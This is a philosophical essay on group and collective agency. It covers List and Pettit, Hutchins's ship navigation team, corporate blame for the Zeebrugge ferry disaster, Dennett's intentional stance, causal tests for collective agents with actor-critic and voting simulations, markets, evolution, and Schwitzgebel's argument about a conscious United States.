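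List and Pettit (2011) allow that a group agent could exist without a joint intention among its members, and List (2015) repeats that joint agency is not strictly necessary for group agency. In a hypothetical smuggling ring whose founder has died, drivers collect sealed boxes, a clerk pays invoices, and a landlord rents out sheds, all following instructions that arrive automatically. None of them knows that the others exist, and the ring changes its routes when the police close a road. Pettit's 2023 account implies that these people are hardly members of the ring, but the ring might still meet List's three conditions. Pettit's requirement may be better for deciding who belongs to a group agent than whether one exists.

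### Finding a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins found that even willing, well-informed members of a group may have no idea how it manages part of its task. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he described the navigation team on a US Navy ship, which worked out the ship's position every few minutes when near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and read their compass bearings. Another sailor recorded the bearings, and the plotter drew each one as a line on the chart. Three lines usually formed a small triangle, which showed roughly where the ship was. The plotter then predicted the ship's next position and chose landmarks for the next round.

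No one performed the whole computation. The sailors sighting the landmarks did not need the chart, and the plotter did not need to see the landmarks. Hutchins concluded that the team had cognitive abilities that studying its members separately would not reveal. A single navigator could do the whole task in open water, though, where there was more time.

A more surprising case came when the main compass failed as the ship was entering harbour. The team now had to use a magnetic compass and calculate each bearing by adding four numbers:

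true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing.

Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north, and the relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the bow. If the compass reads 40 degrees, the corrections are 2 and 14 degrees, and the landmark is 50 degrees to the right of the bow, the true bearing is 106 degrees. At first the plotter and the recorder divided the sums haphazardly. Over dozens of bearings, they settled into an efficient division of labour that neither had planned. Hutchins thought the team had found this solution before any member recognised it.

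The men consciously intended to find the ship's position, but not to divide the calculations as they did. They arrived at that division by each adjusting to what the other had just done, much as in a distributed decision. Even so, the team is a weak candidate for a group agent. The ship's command had given it the goal of finding the position, and Hutchins's evidence covers how the team computed the answer, not whether it could have pursued a different goal.

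### Being rational and reasoning

Pettit distinguishes being rational from reasoning. A dog that sees its owner pick up the lead and runs to the door is rational to some degree, since its beliefs change with the evidence and it acts on them sensibly. To reason, on Pettit's account, it would also have to consider the contents of its beliefs, ask whether one follows from another or conflicts with it, and adjust them accordingly.

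The premise-based procedure can make a court consistent without anyone considering whether its views fit together. A machine could work out the verdict from the votes. In Pettit's straw-vote procedure, by contrast, members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against the group's earlier decisions. If they find a contradiction, they discuss which of the conflicting votes to give up.

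A housing association's board might vote in March to freeze rents, in June to replace every boiler, and in September not to spend any of the reserves. The treasurer then points out that without higher rents, the association can only pay for the boilers out of its reserves. Each decision had a majority, so the votes don't determine which one to reverse. The board has to choose, and it may end up with a combination that no member originally preferred. If it fails to agree, Pettit thinks the members would fail as a group agent and might have to disband.

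It seems fair to say that the association reasons through the treasurer, though one might object that she did all the reasoning herself. Suppose she voted against the rent freeze and still thinks it foolish. When she argues from it, she is reasoning from the association's premises and not her own. Her remark also has an effect it would not have in the pub, because the rules oblige the board to respond. The association could not reason, however, if none of its members could. An ant colony can lower its standards for a nest in an emergency, but no one has found a colony that considers whether two of its standards conflict.

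Organisations can also revise their goals. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded in 1938 to fight polio. Once vaccination had largely brought the disease under control, its leaders could have closed it, but in 1958 they announced that it would turn to birth defects and other conditions. This changed the charity's goal as well as its methods, since preventing birth defects does nothing to fight polio.

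Like Ashby's homeostat, the charity arguably changed everything except its tendency to keep going. Many organisations may do the same, but some choose to close. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation created by the businessman Chuck Feeney, decided to spend all its money and closed in 2020 after giving away about 8 billion dollars. An organisation's procedures can therefore allow it to consider whether it should continue, which is the kind of reflection on one's aims that Frankfurt reserved for persons. Charity law and founding documents restrict what trustees may decide, but trustees can sometimes change those documents, whereas the homeostat could not change its limits.

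### Whether there is anything beyond the members

The philosopher Peter French argued in the 1970s that a corporation has intentions of its own because of its "internal decision structure". *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes this structure as an organisation chart and rules that combine the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez objected that every corporate act still originates in some person. He later added that only beings with conscious minds literally have intentions, and that groups only behave as if they had them.

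Davidson's cook, who was unaware of why he added the spice, does not refute Velasquez, because the cook still had a conscious mind that could hold his aim. But Velasquez needs a reason why all intentions must be held in a conscious mind. If his only reason is that human intentions are, he has assumed that all intentions are like human ones in this respect, which French denies.

Kirk Ludwig has developed the most detailed account of collective action that does without group agents. On his analysis, "we carried the sofa upstairs" means, roughly, that each of us, and no one else, contributed to getting the sofa upstairs. To explain organisations, he adds roles and rules. When a spokesperson signs an agreement, her signature counts as the company's because the people involved accept that she has that role. A court can last for two centuries because different people fill the same roles over time,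 so its survival doesn't require a further being that outlives them.

List and Pettit reply that many different sets of votes can produce the same group belief. O'Madagain explains that they compare this with a shape on a page, which is not identical with any particular collection of dots because different dots could form it. But Ludwig can accept this, since nobody thinks that a shape made of dots is a further thing that acts. The discursive dilemma shows that a group's view on a question need not match its members' views on that question. This does not refute Ludwig either, because he can point to the members' votes on other questions and the rules they follow, which together settle the court's verdict completely.

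List offers a different defence. What happens in a woman's brain and muscles determines her actions, but it is she, not her cerebellum, who raises her arm. That would still be true if surgeons replaced her cerebellum with a tiny agent that did the same job. So a whole's actions do not belong to its parts just because it depends on them, even if the parts are agents. This gives List a good answer to the claim that group agency is impossible. It does less to establish that any particular company is an agent, because Ludwig's description in terms of people and rules may explain everything the company does. If so, the choice between describing the company that way and describing it as an agent may depend on which is more useful, which would not be enough to support List's realism.

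Other critics argue that Pettit's account of how group agents arise is circular. On his account, people become a group agent by adopting a procedure that keeps their collective views consistent. But three strangers whose majority opinions conflict have no reason to care unless they already have to speak as a group, so it seems they must be a group agent before they can become one.

Members can probably start forming a group agent before one exists. Three carpenters might each want a bank to lend them money for a workshop, and know that the bank will refuse unless they give it a single plan it can rely on. They can draw up rules together as a joint action. Early on, they may break the rules whenever it suits them. If they later keep to the rules, even when outvoted, the partnership gradually comes to meet the conditions for agency. The critics are right that some concern for consistency has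 to come first, but the carpenters can have that concern as individuals.

Carol Rovane, who had set out her own theory in *The Bounds of Agency* (1997), later objected that List and Pettit do not go far enough, because they treat each human being as an agent by nature and a group as an agent that people construct. For Rovane, every rational agent is the product of a commitment to rational unity, which means making a set of beliefs, desires and decisions fit together. An agent may match one human life or take in parts of several, and one human being could contain more than one agent. On this account, when the carpenters deliberate entirely from the partnership's point of view, the partnership is the only agent within that part of their lives, rather than a fourth agent served by the three of them.

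Rovane's account fits some cases well. A judge who sets aside her own opinion and asks what follows from her court's earlier decisions seems to have taken up the court's point of view. But she also wants to eat when she is hungry, and that goal doesn't depend on any commitment. A partnership has no body to give it needs, so it would soon have no goals left if its members all stopped caring about its unity. Rovane may be right about how a rational point of view comes about, but that doesn't make the judge's body irrelevant to her being an agent, since most animals have goals without any commitment to rational unity.

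### Blaming a company

In March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep. Managers had dismissed captains' requests for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company. The company was prosecuted for manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because English law required the offence to be proved against an individual senior enough to count as the company's directing mind. Parliament changed this in 2007 by making companies liable for deaths caused by gross failures in how they organise their activities.

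List uses the disaster to illustrate a shortfall of individual blame, which he calls a responsibility gap. He warns that such a gap does not prove that the company is to blame. If a crowd panics because of an unforeseeable accident and people get hurt, it may be that nobody did anything wrong. According to List, the company is a fit target for blame only if it can make judgments about right and wrong and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and has control over its choices.

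The ferry company's own captains had given it the information, and it could have installed the lights. It is less certain whether the company had a working procedure for judging that a practice was wrong. An organisation should not escape blame by being too badly run to have one, so List proposes that powerful organisations should have to show that they have such procedures before they receive a licence. Under this proposal, the ferry company should not have been allowed to operate if it had no such procedure.

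Whether blame can fall on the members instead of the group depends partly on what counts as contributing to a decision. In a committee that votes nine to three, no single member of the majority made the difference. List points out that a less strict test can still count each of them as a contributor. If seven votes are enough, she belongs to a group of seven who would have carried the motion together but not without her. The court in which no judge accepts the verdict is a harder case. List notes that if members are responsible only for outcomes they voted for, none of those judges is responsible. Yet each premise passed by a single vote, so all the judges helped to produce the verdict and could have known that they were doing so. They may still not be at fault, since each answered every question honestly.

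Blame also seems to presuppose feelings. The eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor Edward Thurlow is said to have remarked that corporations have neither bodies to punish nor souls to condemn. If blaming someone means wanting her to feel guilty, it is pointless to blame a company that feels nothing, and List thinks companies feel nothing. His three conditions don't include feelings, but a critic could argue that the first depends on them indirectly. Someone who had never minded anything might learn a list of forbidden acts without grasping why they were wrong.

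Unlike a person who doesn't mind if passengers drown, a company can learn why it matters from people who do mind, just as it learns about the weather from its captains. To do so, it needs rules that let their objections change what it does. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can even have something that works like guilt, if it acknowledges what it did, accepts the burden of putting it right and changes so that it won't do it again.

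This covers most of what people ask for when they blame a company, though not the wish to see the wrongdoer suffer. A fine may not satisfy that wish, because the people who lose money are shareholders and employees, some of whom had nothing to do with the harm. List also mentions restrictions on what a company may do. An order not to sail until the bridge had warning lights would have given the ferry company a reason to install them, whether or not it could feel remorse.

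## Telling an agent from a mere feedback system

A ferry company that installs warning lights under a court order is responding to its circumstances, but so is a thermostat that turns on a boiler. If agency required only feedback, almost anything stable would be an agent. Gardner and Baulin note in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) that broad formal definitions can end up including thermostats and even soap bubbles. A bubble springs back into a sphere after a puff of air. A good test has to exclude the bubble but include cats and spiders, which a test based on language or reflection would exclude.

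### Predicting from beliefs and desires

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out what it consists of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. This lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but the method fails if something stops the clock from working as designed, such as being filled with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

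In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate the car's path through every junction.

For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it has beliefs in the fullest sense. He raised the objection himself that this could make a lectern a believer. If it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit, so attributing them adds nothing to our prediction.

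Dennett counts the thermostat as having beliefs, but only barely. It might have half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold. Even that is generous, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. As it gained abilities such as recognising shivering people, buying its own fuel and inferring from a calendar that Winnipeg will be cold, it would fit fewer and fewer other jobs, and its states would be more and more definitely about the warmth of this room. Dennett sees no point along the way at which real representation begins.

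Dennett argues that although taking the intentional stance is a choice, whether it works is an objective fact. One objection is that agency is then only a shortcut for limited thinkers, since an engineer can understand a thermostat without giving it beliefs, and a clever enough Martian could do the same with us. Dennett replies that the Martian might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she orders 500 shares, but would not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

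Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what the Martian misses. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. A grid of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to list. If the rows alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few errors, one can describe the grid by giving the rule and then the errors. Naming one of 900 positions takes 10 bits, so 20 errors add only 200 bits. As errors multiply, the saving shrinks and eventually disappears.

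Treating a person as an agent greatly simplifies predicting what she will do. "She will duck if you throw a brick at her" replaces an impossible calculation about light, nerves and muscles. Treating the heater as an agent simplifies hardly anything, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is no shorter than "it comes on below 20 degrees". That seems a better reason to hesitate to call the heater an agent than the fact that it is a machine.

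### What might have to be inside

Most defenders of the standard theory of action think an agent must have the right internal states, however well its behaviour can be predicted. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted the pattern in a person's behaviour to match a pattern of structures in her brain. On a view like this, two systems could behave the same way even though only one is an agent.

Dennett thinks such structures may well exist but don't have to. Many small processes can together produce an orderly result even if none of them has that order itself, and a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although they aren't represented anywhere in the bird. The swarm fits this reply well, since no bee represents one cavity as better than another. But a realist with liberal standards might accept the number of dancers for each site as the swarm's representation of its options, because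 those numbers vary with the quality of the sites and drive the choice.

Some recent proposals also set criteria for a system's internal workings. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires, among other things, an "outcome model", the ability to represent how actions lead to outcomes.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour can be a misleading guide to agency, just as the best poker player at the table may lose to bad cards. They sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react only to the present input, Class II systems have a memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules in response to their past activity. On their account, only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough.

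The classes are hard to apply. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. The chemical tags on a bacterium's receptors are a memory of the last few seconds, but they also change how the receptors respond, so they could count as a change of rule. Ashby's homeostat, which rewired itself when its magnets strayed too far, seems to reach Class III.

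Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, excludes the thermostat without examining its internal workings. He allows an explanation by wants and thoughts only where it unites episodes that nothing simpler unites. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, and does nothing else, that rule covers all its behaviour and "it wants food" adds nothing. Another animal might dig in one place, give chase in another and climb in a third, in response to sights and smells that have nothing in common except that food was available. Only "it wants food" connects these episodes.

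Bennett's account also allows for mistakes. When an animal snaps at a flying scrap of bark, its situation seems, to its senses, like one in which it could catch a fly. The account handles failure better than the definition of minimal agency did, but it is much stricter. A bacterium that swims for longer when a concentration rises looks more like the creature with the tentacles. It might still be an agent, but not one with wants and thoughts.

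### Replacing a group with one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn Dennett's approach into a formal test for groups. They start with a detailed causal model of the members and what each responds to, then look for a simpler model in which one agent pursues one goal. Next they change something in the detailed model, make the corresponding change in the simple one, and compare what the group does with what the single agent would do. If the two models agree under all such changes, the group is a collective agent in their sense. The test needs these changes because past behaviour alone fits too many goals, just as the temperatures in the leaky room fitted both 18 and 20 degrees.

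To state what an agent is in such a model, let *s* be the rule by which a system acts and *c* everything else in the model, including how the surroundings work. A utility function *U* gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The system is an agent with utility *U* if, for every *c*, it adopts a rule that makes the expected utility as high as possible:

*s*(*c*) ∈ arg max<sub>*s*′</sub> E[*U* | *s*′, *c*].

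The paper allows for other standards of rationality, but this one, called best response, is the main one.

As it stands, the definition admits everything. Let *U* be 7 whatever happens. Every rule then does equally well, so a rock pursues this "goal" perfectly. The description never makes a false prediction, because it makes no prediction at all. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also acts differently, given the same observations, in at least two settings *c* and *c*′:

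P(action | observations, *c*) ≠ P(action | observations, *c*′).

An ordinary thermostat fails this condition. If an electrician reversed the boiler so that it cooled the room, something trying to keep the room warm would reverse its rule too, but the thermostat would keep switching the boiler on as the room got colder. The heater with a second loop, which tries new settings until the room is back within limits, would change its rule and so comes closer to passing.

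The extra condition does not by itself rule out constant utility functions. A device that changed its rule erratically whenever anything else changed would satisfy the condition and still maximise a utility function that always equals 7. One also has to exclude constant functions, so that some of the things the system might do would serve the supposed goal worse than others.

A group can share a goal and still not behave as a single agent. If two friends lose each other in a city, meeting at the museum café might be worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the station 1, and missing each other nothing. If each expects the other to be at the station, each does best by going there, so they stay with the worse option. A single agent controlling both would send them to the café, so modelling the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction. The model gives the right prediction if each friend chooses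 assuming that the other will adapt to her choice.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if no member would change its own rule in response to changes elsewhere. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps all the information the members observe.

### An actor and a critic

The first example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a reward, a number that scores the results. An actor-critic system has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and its utility is that prediction, so neither part's utility is the reward itself.

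Suppose a robot can turn left or right. Turning left leads to a bright room 25 per cent of the time and turning right 75 per cent of the time; otherwise the robot ends up in a dark room. It has an 80 per cent chance of a reward of 1 in the bright room and a 20 per cent chance in the dark one. An accurate critic scores the two actions as follows:

left: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

right: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

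The actor turns right. If someone swaps the chances of reward in the two rooms, the scores swap too and the actor turns left. A single agent maximising reward would have made the same choices as the actor in both cases, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities. The simple model leaves out the critic and has one agent that maximises reward.

Treating the actor and critic as one agent explains why the system steers towards the rewarded room. A standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither part alone has any incentive to influence which room the robot enters. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the one-agent description, but without an argument for it. The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. If the critic overrated the dark room, the actor would go there, and the system would no longer maximise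 reward.

### Five countries and a thousand voters

The second example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is her own country's pollution, *Q* is the total for all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. Jørgensen and colleagues lowered the citizens' *a* by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how the votes would come out. They then tried to predict these results by treating each country as one agent with utility *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Such a country pollutes up to the point where a little more would do it as much harm as good:

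*A* − 2*Bq* − 2*DQ* = 0, which gives *q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

The team trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated changes to learn how the citizens' preferences affect *A*/*B*, then tested it on another 500. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the level of pollution before any change.

| Voting rule | Error with one agent per country | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
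|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make it in their interest to report truthfully, and the country chooses whatever gives its citizens the highest total utility. Adding formulas of the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*² gives another formula of the same form, so the one-agent model was bound to fit. The 95.0 per cent therefore measures only how well the network learned. Median voting doesn't guarantee such a fit, so the 88.6 per cent is more informative. Citizens who disagreed about pollution produced a country that responded much as if it had a single set of preferences.

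A random dictator is a citizen drawn by lot who decides for everyone. After each draw, the country acts on the dictator's coherent goal, but that goal does not carry over to the next draw. Still, the poor score is weak evidence about agency, because no model that gives a single figure could predict the draw.

The baseline is also easy to beat because it ignores the changes. A network that predicted pollution directly, without modelling any agents, might have done as well as the one-agent model. Without that comparison, the simulation shows that we can treat these countries as agents, but not how much doing so helps.

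Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency. A group can pass their test without maintaining a boundary, and without anything being good or bad for it. The models also describe only groups that have settled into a stable arrangement. They do not explain how groups reach that arrangement, or cover groups whose members keep adjusting to one another in a cycle.

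### Does a market want anything?

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek considered what happens when tin becomes scarce. The price rises, and thousands of users cut back, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. According to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Hayek asked how trading can coordinate private information scattered among many buyers and sellers to reach an efficient result at stable prices.

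Negative feedback is part of the answer. When the price is too low, buyers want more than sellers offer, some of them bid higher, and the gap shrinks. The price eventually settles, as the leaky room's temperature did at 18 degrees, but nobody has set a target for it the way someone sets a dial to 20.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers, restricted only from paying more for goods than they were worth to the buyer or selling them for less than they cost the seller. These markets achieved nearly 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction rather than the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

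For example, suppose a lamp is worth £10 to one buyer and £6 to another, and two sellers can supply one each, at costs of £3 and £8. The largest possible gain is £7, from a trade between the £10 buyer and the £3 seller. If all four trade, the total gain is only £5, whoever trades with whom. Without the restriction, random traders may well continue until everyone has traded. Under the restriction, the other two cannot trade after the £10 buyer and the £3 seller have made their deal, so the total gain stays at £7. An auction makes that deal likely to come first, because the £10 buyer can bid higher than her rival and the £3 seller can ask for less than his.

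Gjerstad and Shachat object that the restriction describes the traders rather than the market. An auctioneer doesn't know what a lamp is worth to a buyer and so could not stop her from overpaying. A trader who follows the restriction is refusing to make a loss, which is a modest form of rationality, and random programs without it did not reach efficient outcomes. They also deny that prices settled down. In the simulations with random traders, the standard deviation of prices was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with people. Programs that learned from earlier bids which offers were likely to succeed came close to the human figure, with 1.74.

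They seem right on both points, but refusing a loss is very different from aiming at efficiency for the whole market. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) writes that some market outcomes are robust to differences in traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to them. Gains from trade seem to be robust, and steady prices seem to be sensitive.

A simple competitive market might even pass the causal test. If someone changes a buyer's valuation or a seller's costs, we can still predict who will end up with a lamp by treating the market as a single agent that hands out lamps to maximize the total gain. But the result depends on which changes we test. If the sellers merge and hold back lamps to raise the price, the total gain falls, and nothing in the market responds to that fall. A new seller may enter, but she is responding to the chance of profit. By contrast,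 when a bee colony's brood gets cold, bees respond to the cold itself. Efficiency is therefore better described as a frequent result of markets than as their goal.

### Natural selection and unity of purpose

Wings and eyes look designed, and biologists often write as if natural selection had chosen them. Dennett goes further, arguing that what an animal wants depends on what "Mother Nature" designed it to do. Bennett replies that people attributed wants to animals for centuries before anyone thought of evolution, though he agrees that evolution and the pursuit of a goal have something in common.

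The intentional stance is more useful for bacteria than for the lectern. A doctor who expects bacteria to find a way round an antibiotic will often be right. Some pump the drug out and others break it down, much as Romeo might climb the wall or go round it.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha proposes that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. A hare's legs, ears and brown coat, for example, all help it to survive and reproduce. Sometimes the unity is incomplete. In mice, a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype spreads at the expense of the rest of the animal. Males with one copy can pass it to 90 per cent or more of their young, instead of the usual half, even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth.

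By this standard natural selection is a poor candidate, because it made hares better at escaping foxes and foxes better at catching hares. It is also hard to say that both changes serve the goal of fitness, because selection can lower the fitness of everything it acts on. Suppose each tree in a grove of short trees leaves 10 seedlings. A taller tree gets more light and leaves 12, so tall trees spread. Once all the trees are tall, none gets extra light, and each leaves only 8 because it has put so much into its trunk. A short tree in their shade would leave 4, so the grove stays tall. Saying that selection aims only at whatever outbreeds its neighbours just restates how selection works, in the same way that saying the marble aims to roll downhill just restates how it moves.

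Unity of purpose can't simply replace the causal test for groups of people. The two friends shared a purpose but failed the test, while the citizens under median voting disagreed and their countries did well on it. Buyers and sellers want different things, but so do the members of most committees. A group probably needs its members' actions to serve one goal, even if they want different things, as when the outvoted carpenter still builds to the partnership's plan.

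### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test can settle whether a system is an agent until someone has chosen a frame of reference. They examine each condition for minimal agency. Someone has to decide where the system ends, since a man's stick can count as part of him or of his surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that a cell draws its own boundary, but that answer does not help with a thermostat. Someone also has to decide which variables go into the causal model used to identify the source of an action.

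Goals raise the same difficulty. We can say that a broken thermostat that always gives the setting 20 has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out these goals requires a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Adaptation requires a similar decision. A working thermostat changes its output with the temperature but never changes its rule, so whether it adapts depends on which kind of change we count. Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, though they have not yet defined a frame precisely or proved their claim.

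*Agency in Physics* (2020) takes the more radical view that the agent in any account is the system whose physical links the account leaves out. If a physicist describes the compression of a gas without asking what caused it, the "agent" could be a person pushing a piston or the wind coming down a mountain. This may capture how physicists use the word, but it doesn't explain how the person differs from the wind.

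Agency could depend on a frame and still belong to the system, though Kagan and colleagues object that it would then belong to the observer's perspective instead. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, regardless of what anyone prefers. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the same series of dots. One uses a simple rule and puts up with many errors, and the other uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. Both can get rich, but only if the patterns they bet on are really there.

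Some frames are also better than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might choose between them by how well they predict or explain. Assuming that the rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity, but assuming that the cheetah wants the gazelle lets us predict that the cheetah will turn left when the gazelle does.

Whether the swarm counts as a non-trivial agent can still depend on which reasonable model is used. If a model treats the quality of each cavity as something the scouts observe, their rules stay the same whatever the cavities are like, and the swarm is not a non-trivial agent. If the model leaves out the scouting and includes only the swarm's choice and its consequences, the choice changes when someone replaces a good cavity with a bad one, and the swarm comes close to qualifying. A biologist who wants to know how the bees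 choose a cavity needs the first model, while the second is more useful to a beekeeper who wants the swarm to move into her box.

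## Consciousness in groups and whose goals they are

The biologist and the beekeeper can each choose the model of the swarm that suits her. Someone who thinks that goals must be conscious could object that this choice is the problem. If the swarm experiences nothing, then nothing matters to it, and its goals are only ones we attribute to it to predict where the bees will go. On this view, a colony that freezes in January has changed, but the change is a failure only to an onlooker who cares about bees.

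### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle compared three remarks about thirst. A man who says "I am thirsty" reports a desire to drink, which is about drinking however others interpret it. This is original intentionality, which Searle called "intrinsic". The French sentence "j'ai soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Someone who says her lawn is thirsty means only that the grass behaves as if it wanted water. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle thought that the derived intentionality of language depends on the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. By this standard, the heater's setting refers to 20 degrees only because the householder gives it that meaning,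 and the swarm only behaves as if it wanted the hollow oak.

Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, discusses Searle's Connection Principle, that every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness. Under this principle, people can have goals without always being aware of them, just as a man who hasn't thought about his childhood home for years still has a memory of it because he could bring it to mind.

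Searle's argument for the principle begins with a man who knows no chemistry. He can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same substance. Searle held that no outside description of the man's behaviour or neurons could settle which he wanted, since he would reach for the same glass in either case. But he also thought that an unconscious desire consists only of neurons while it is unconscious. He concluded that it is a desire for water only because those neurons could produce a conscious thought of water. Davidson's cook meets this condition because he could have become aware that he wanted a tastier stew, but the swarm meets it only if a swarm can be conscious.

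Critics have asked what Searle's phrase "accessible in principle" allows. If brain damage permanently stopped a woman from noticing a certain desire, Searle wanted to still count it as a desire, presumably because the same brain state makes other people aware of theirs. But many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" and not in "singer", and if they learned that to "spling" is to hop backwards, they would leave the "g" out of "splinger" too. They seem to follow a rule that they cannot bring to mind. If other people were aware of following that rule, and their brains were in the same state when they did, then by Searle's reasoning the rule should be accessible in principle to the first group as well, even though he meant to exclude rules of this kind.

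Dennett objects that the principle would leave biologists unable to tell whether their explanations were true. They might find that one state of a spider's nervous system represents where the fly is, another the best route to it, and a third the second-best route. Searle held that a creature is either conscious or not, and admitted he had no idea whether fleas, crabs or snails are. Under the principle, if the spider is not conscious, the biologists have described nothing real, even if they can predict its path well.

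A group's states might at least have functions, even if they are not conscious. Searle denied even this, because he thought that a heart has no function apart from those of its effects that we happen to value. Dennett points out that, on this view, a biologist who thinks eagles' wings are for flying is no closer to the truth than one who thinks they are racks for decorative feathers. Searle's view is hard to believe, but anyone who holds that goals must be conscious needs something like it, because if wings can really be for flying, a search for a nest can really fail even if no one consciously set the goal.

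The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a bee's dance is about a location because bees inherited dancing from ancestors whose dances helped the colony when they matched the location of something useful. A dance that sends bees to an empty field is a mistake by that standard, whether or not any bee is conscious. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) uses Millikan's theory to defend the idea of mental processes that can never become conscious.

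Dennett went further and argued that people do not have original intentionality either. He described an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when it accepts a quarter. If someone ships it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight works just as well, what that state is about depends on what people now use the machine for. Dennett thought people are in a similar position, since natural selection built them to preserve their genes. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that he does not establish this for thoughts. He also seems to claim both that human intentionality is derived and that derived and original intentionality do not differ, and it is hard to see how both could be true.

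Millikan's account answers Searle better than Dennett's does, because it allows for mistakes without treating people as somebody's machines. But it does not entirely answer the worry about the frozen colony. Jonas traced the ship's course back to somebody who wanted something for its own sake. The need for a home can be traced back only to the colony, since no householder or commander gave the bees their task. In that sense the goal is the colony's own. But a system can have its own goal without caring whether it succeeds. To care, the colony itself would have to be conscious, which is a stranger idea than its members being conscious.

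### Is the United States conscious?

Materialists think people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that they should apply the same reasoning to the United States.

1. Consciousness depends on how matter is organised.
2. Rabbits are conscious.
3. Aliens that behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies were very unlike ours.
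4. Some of those aliens could be scattered in space, or made up of smaller animals.
5. So neither a scattered body, nor animal parts, nor modest intelligence prevents something from being conscious.
6. The United States has the features that materialists usually offer to explain consciousness, to at least the same degree as a rabbit.
7. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

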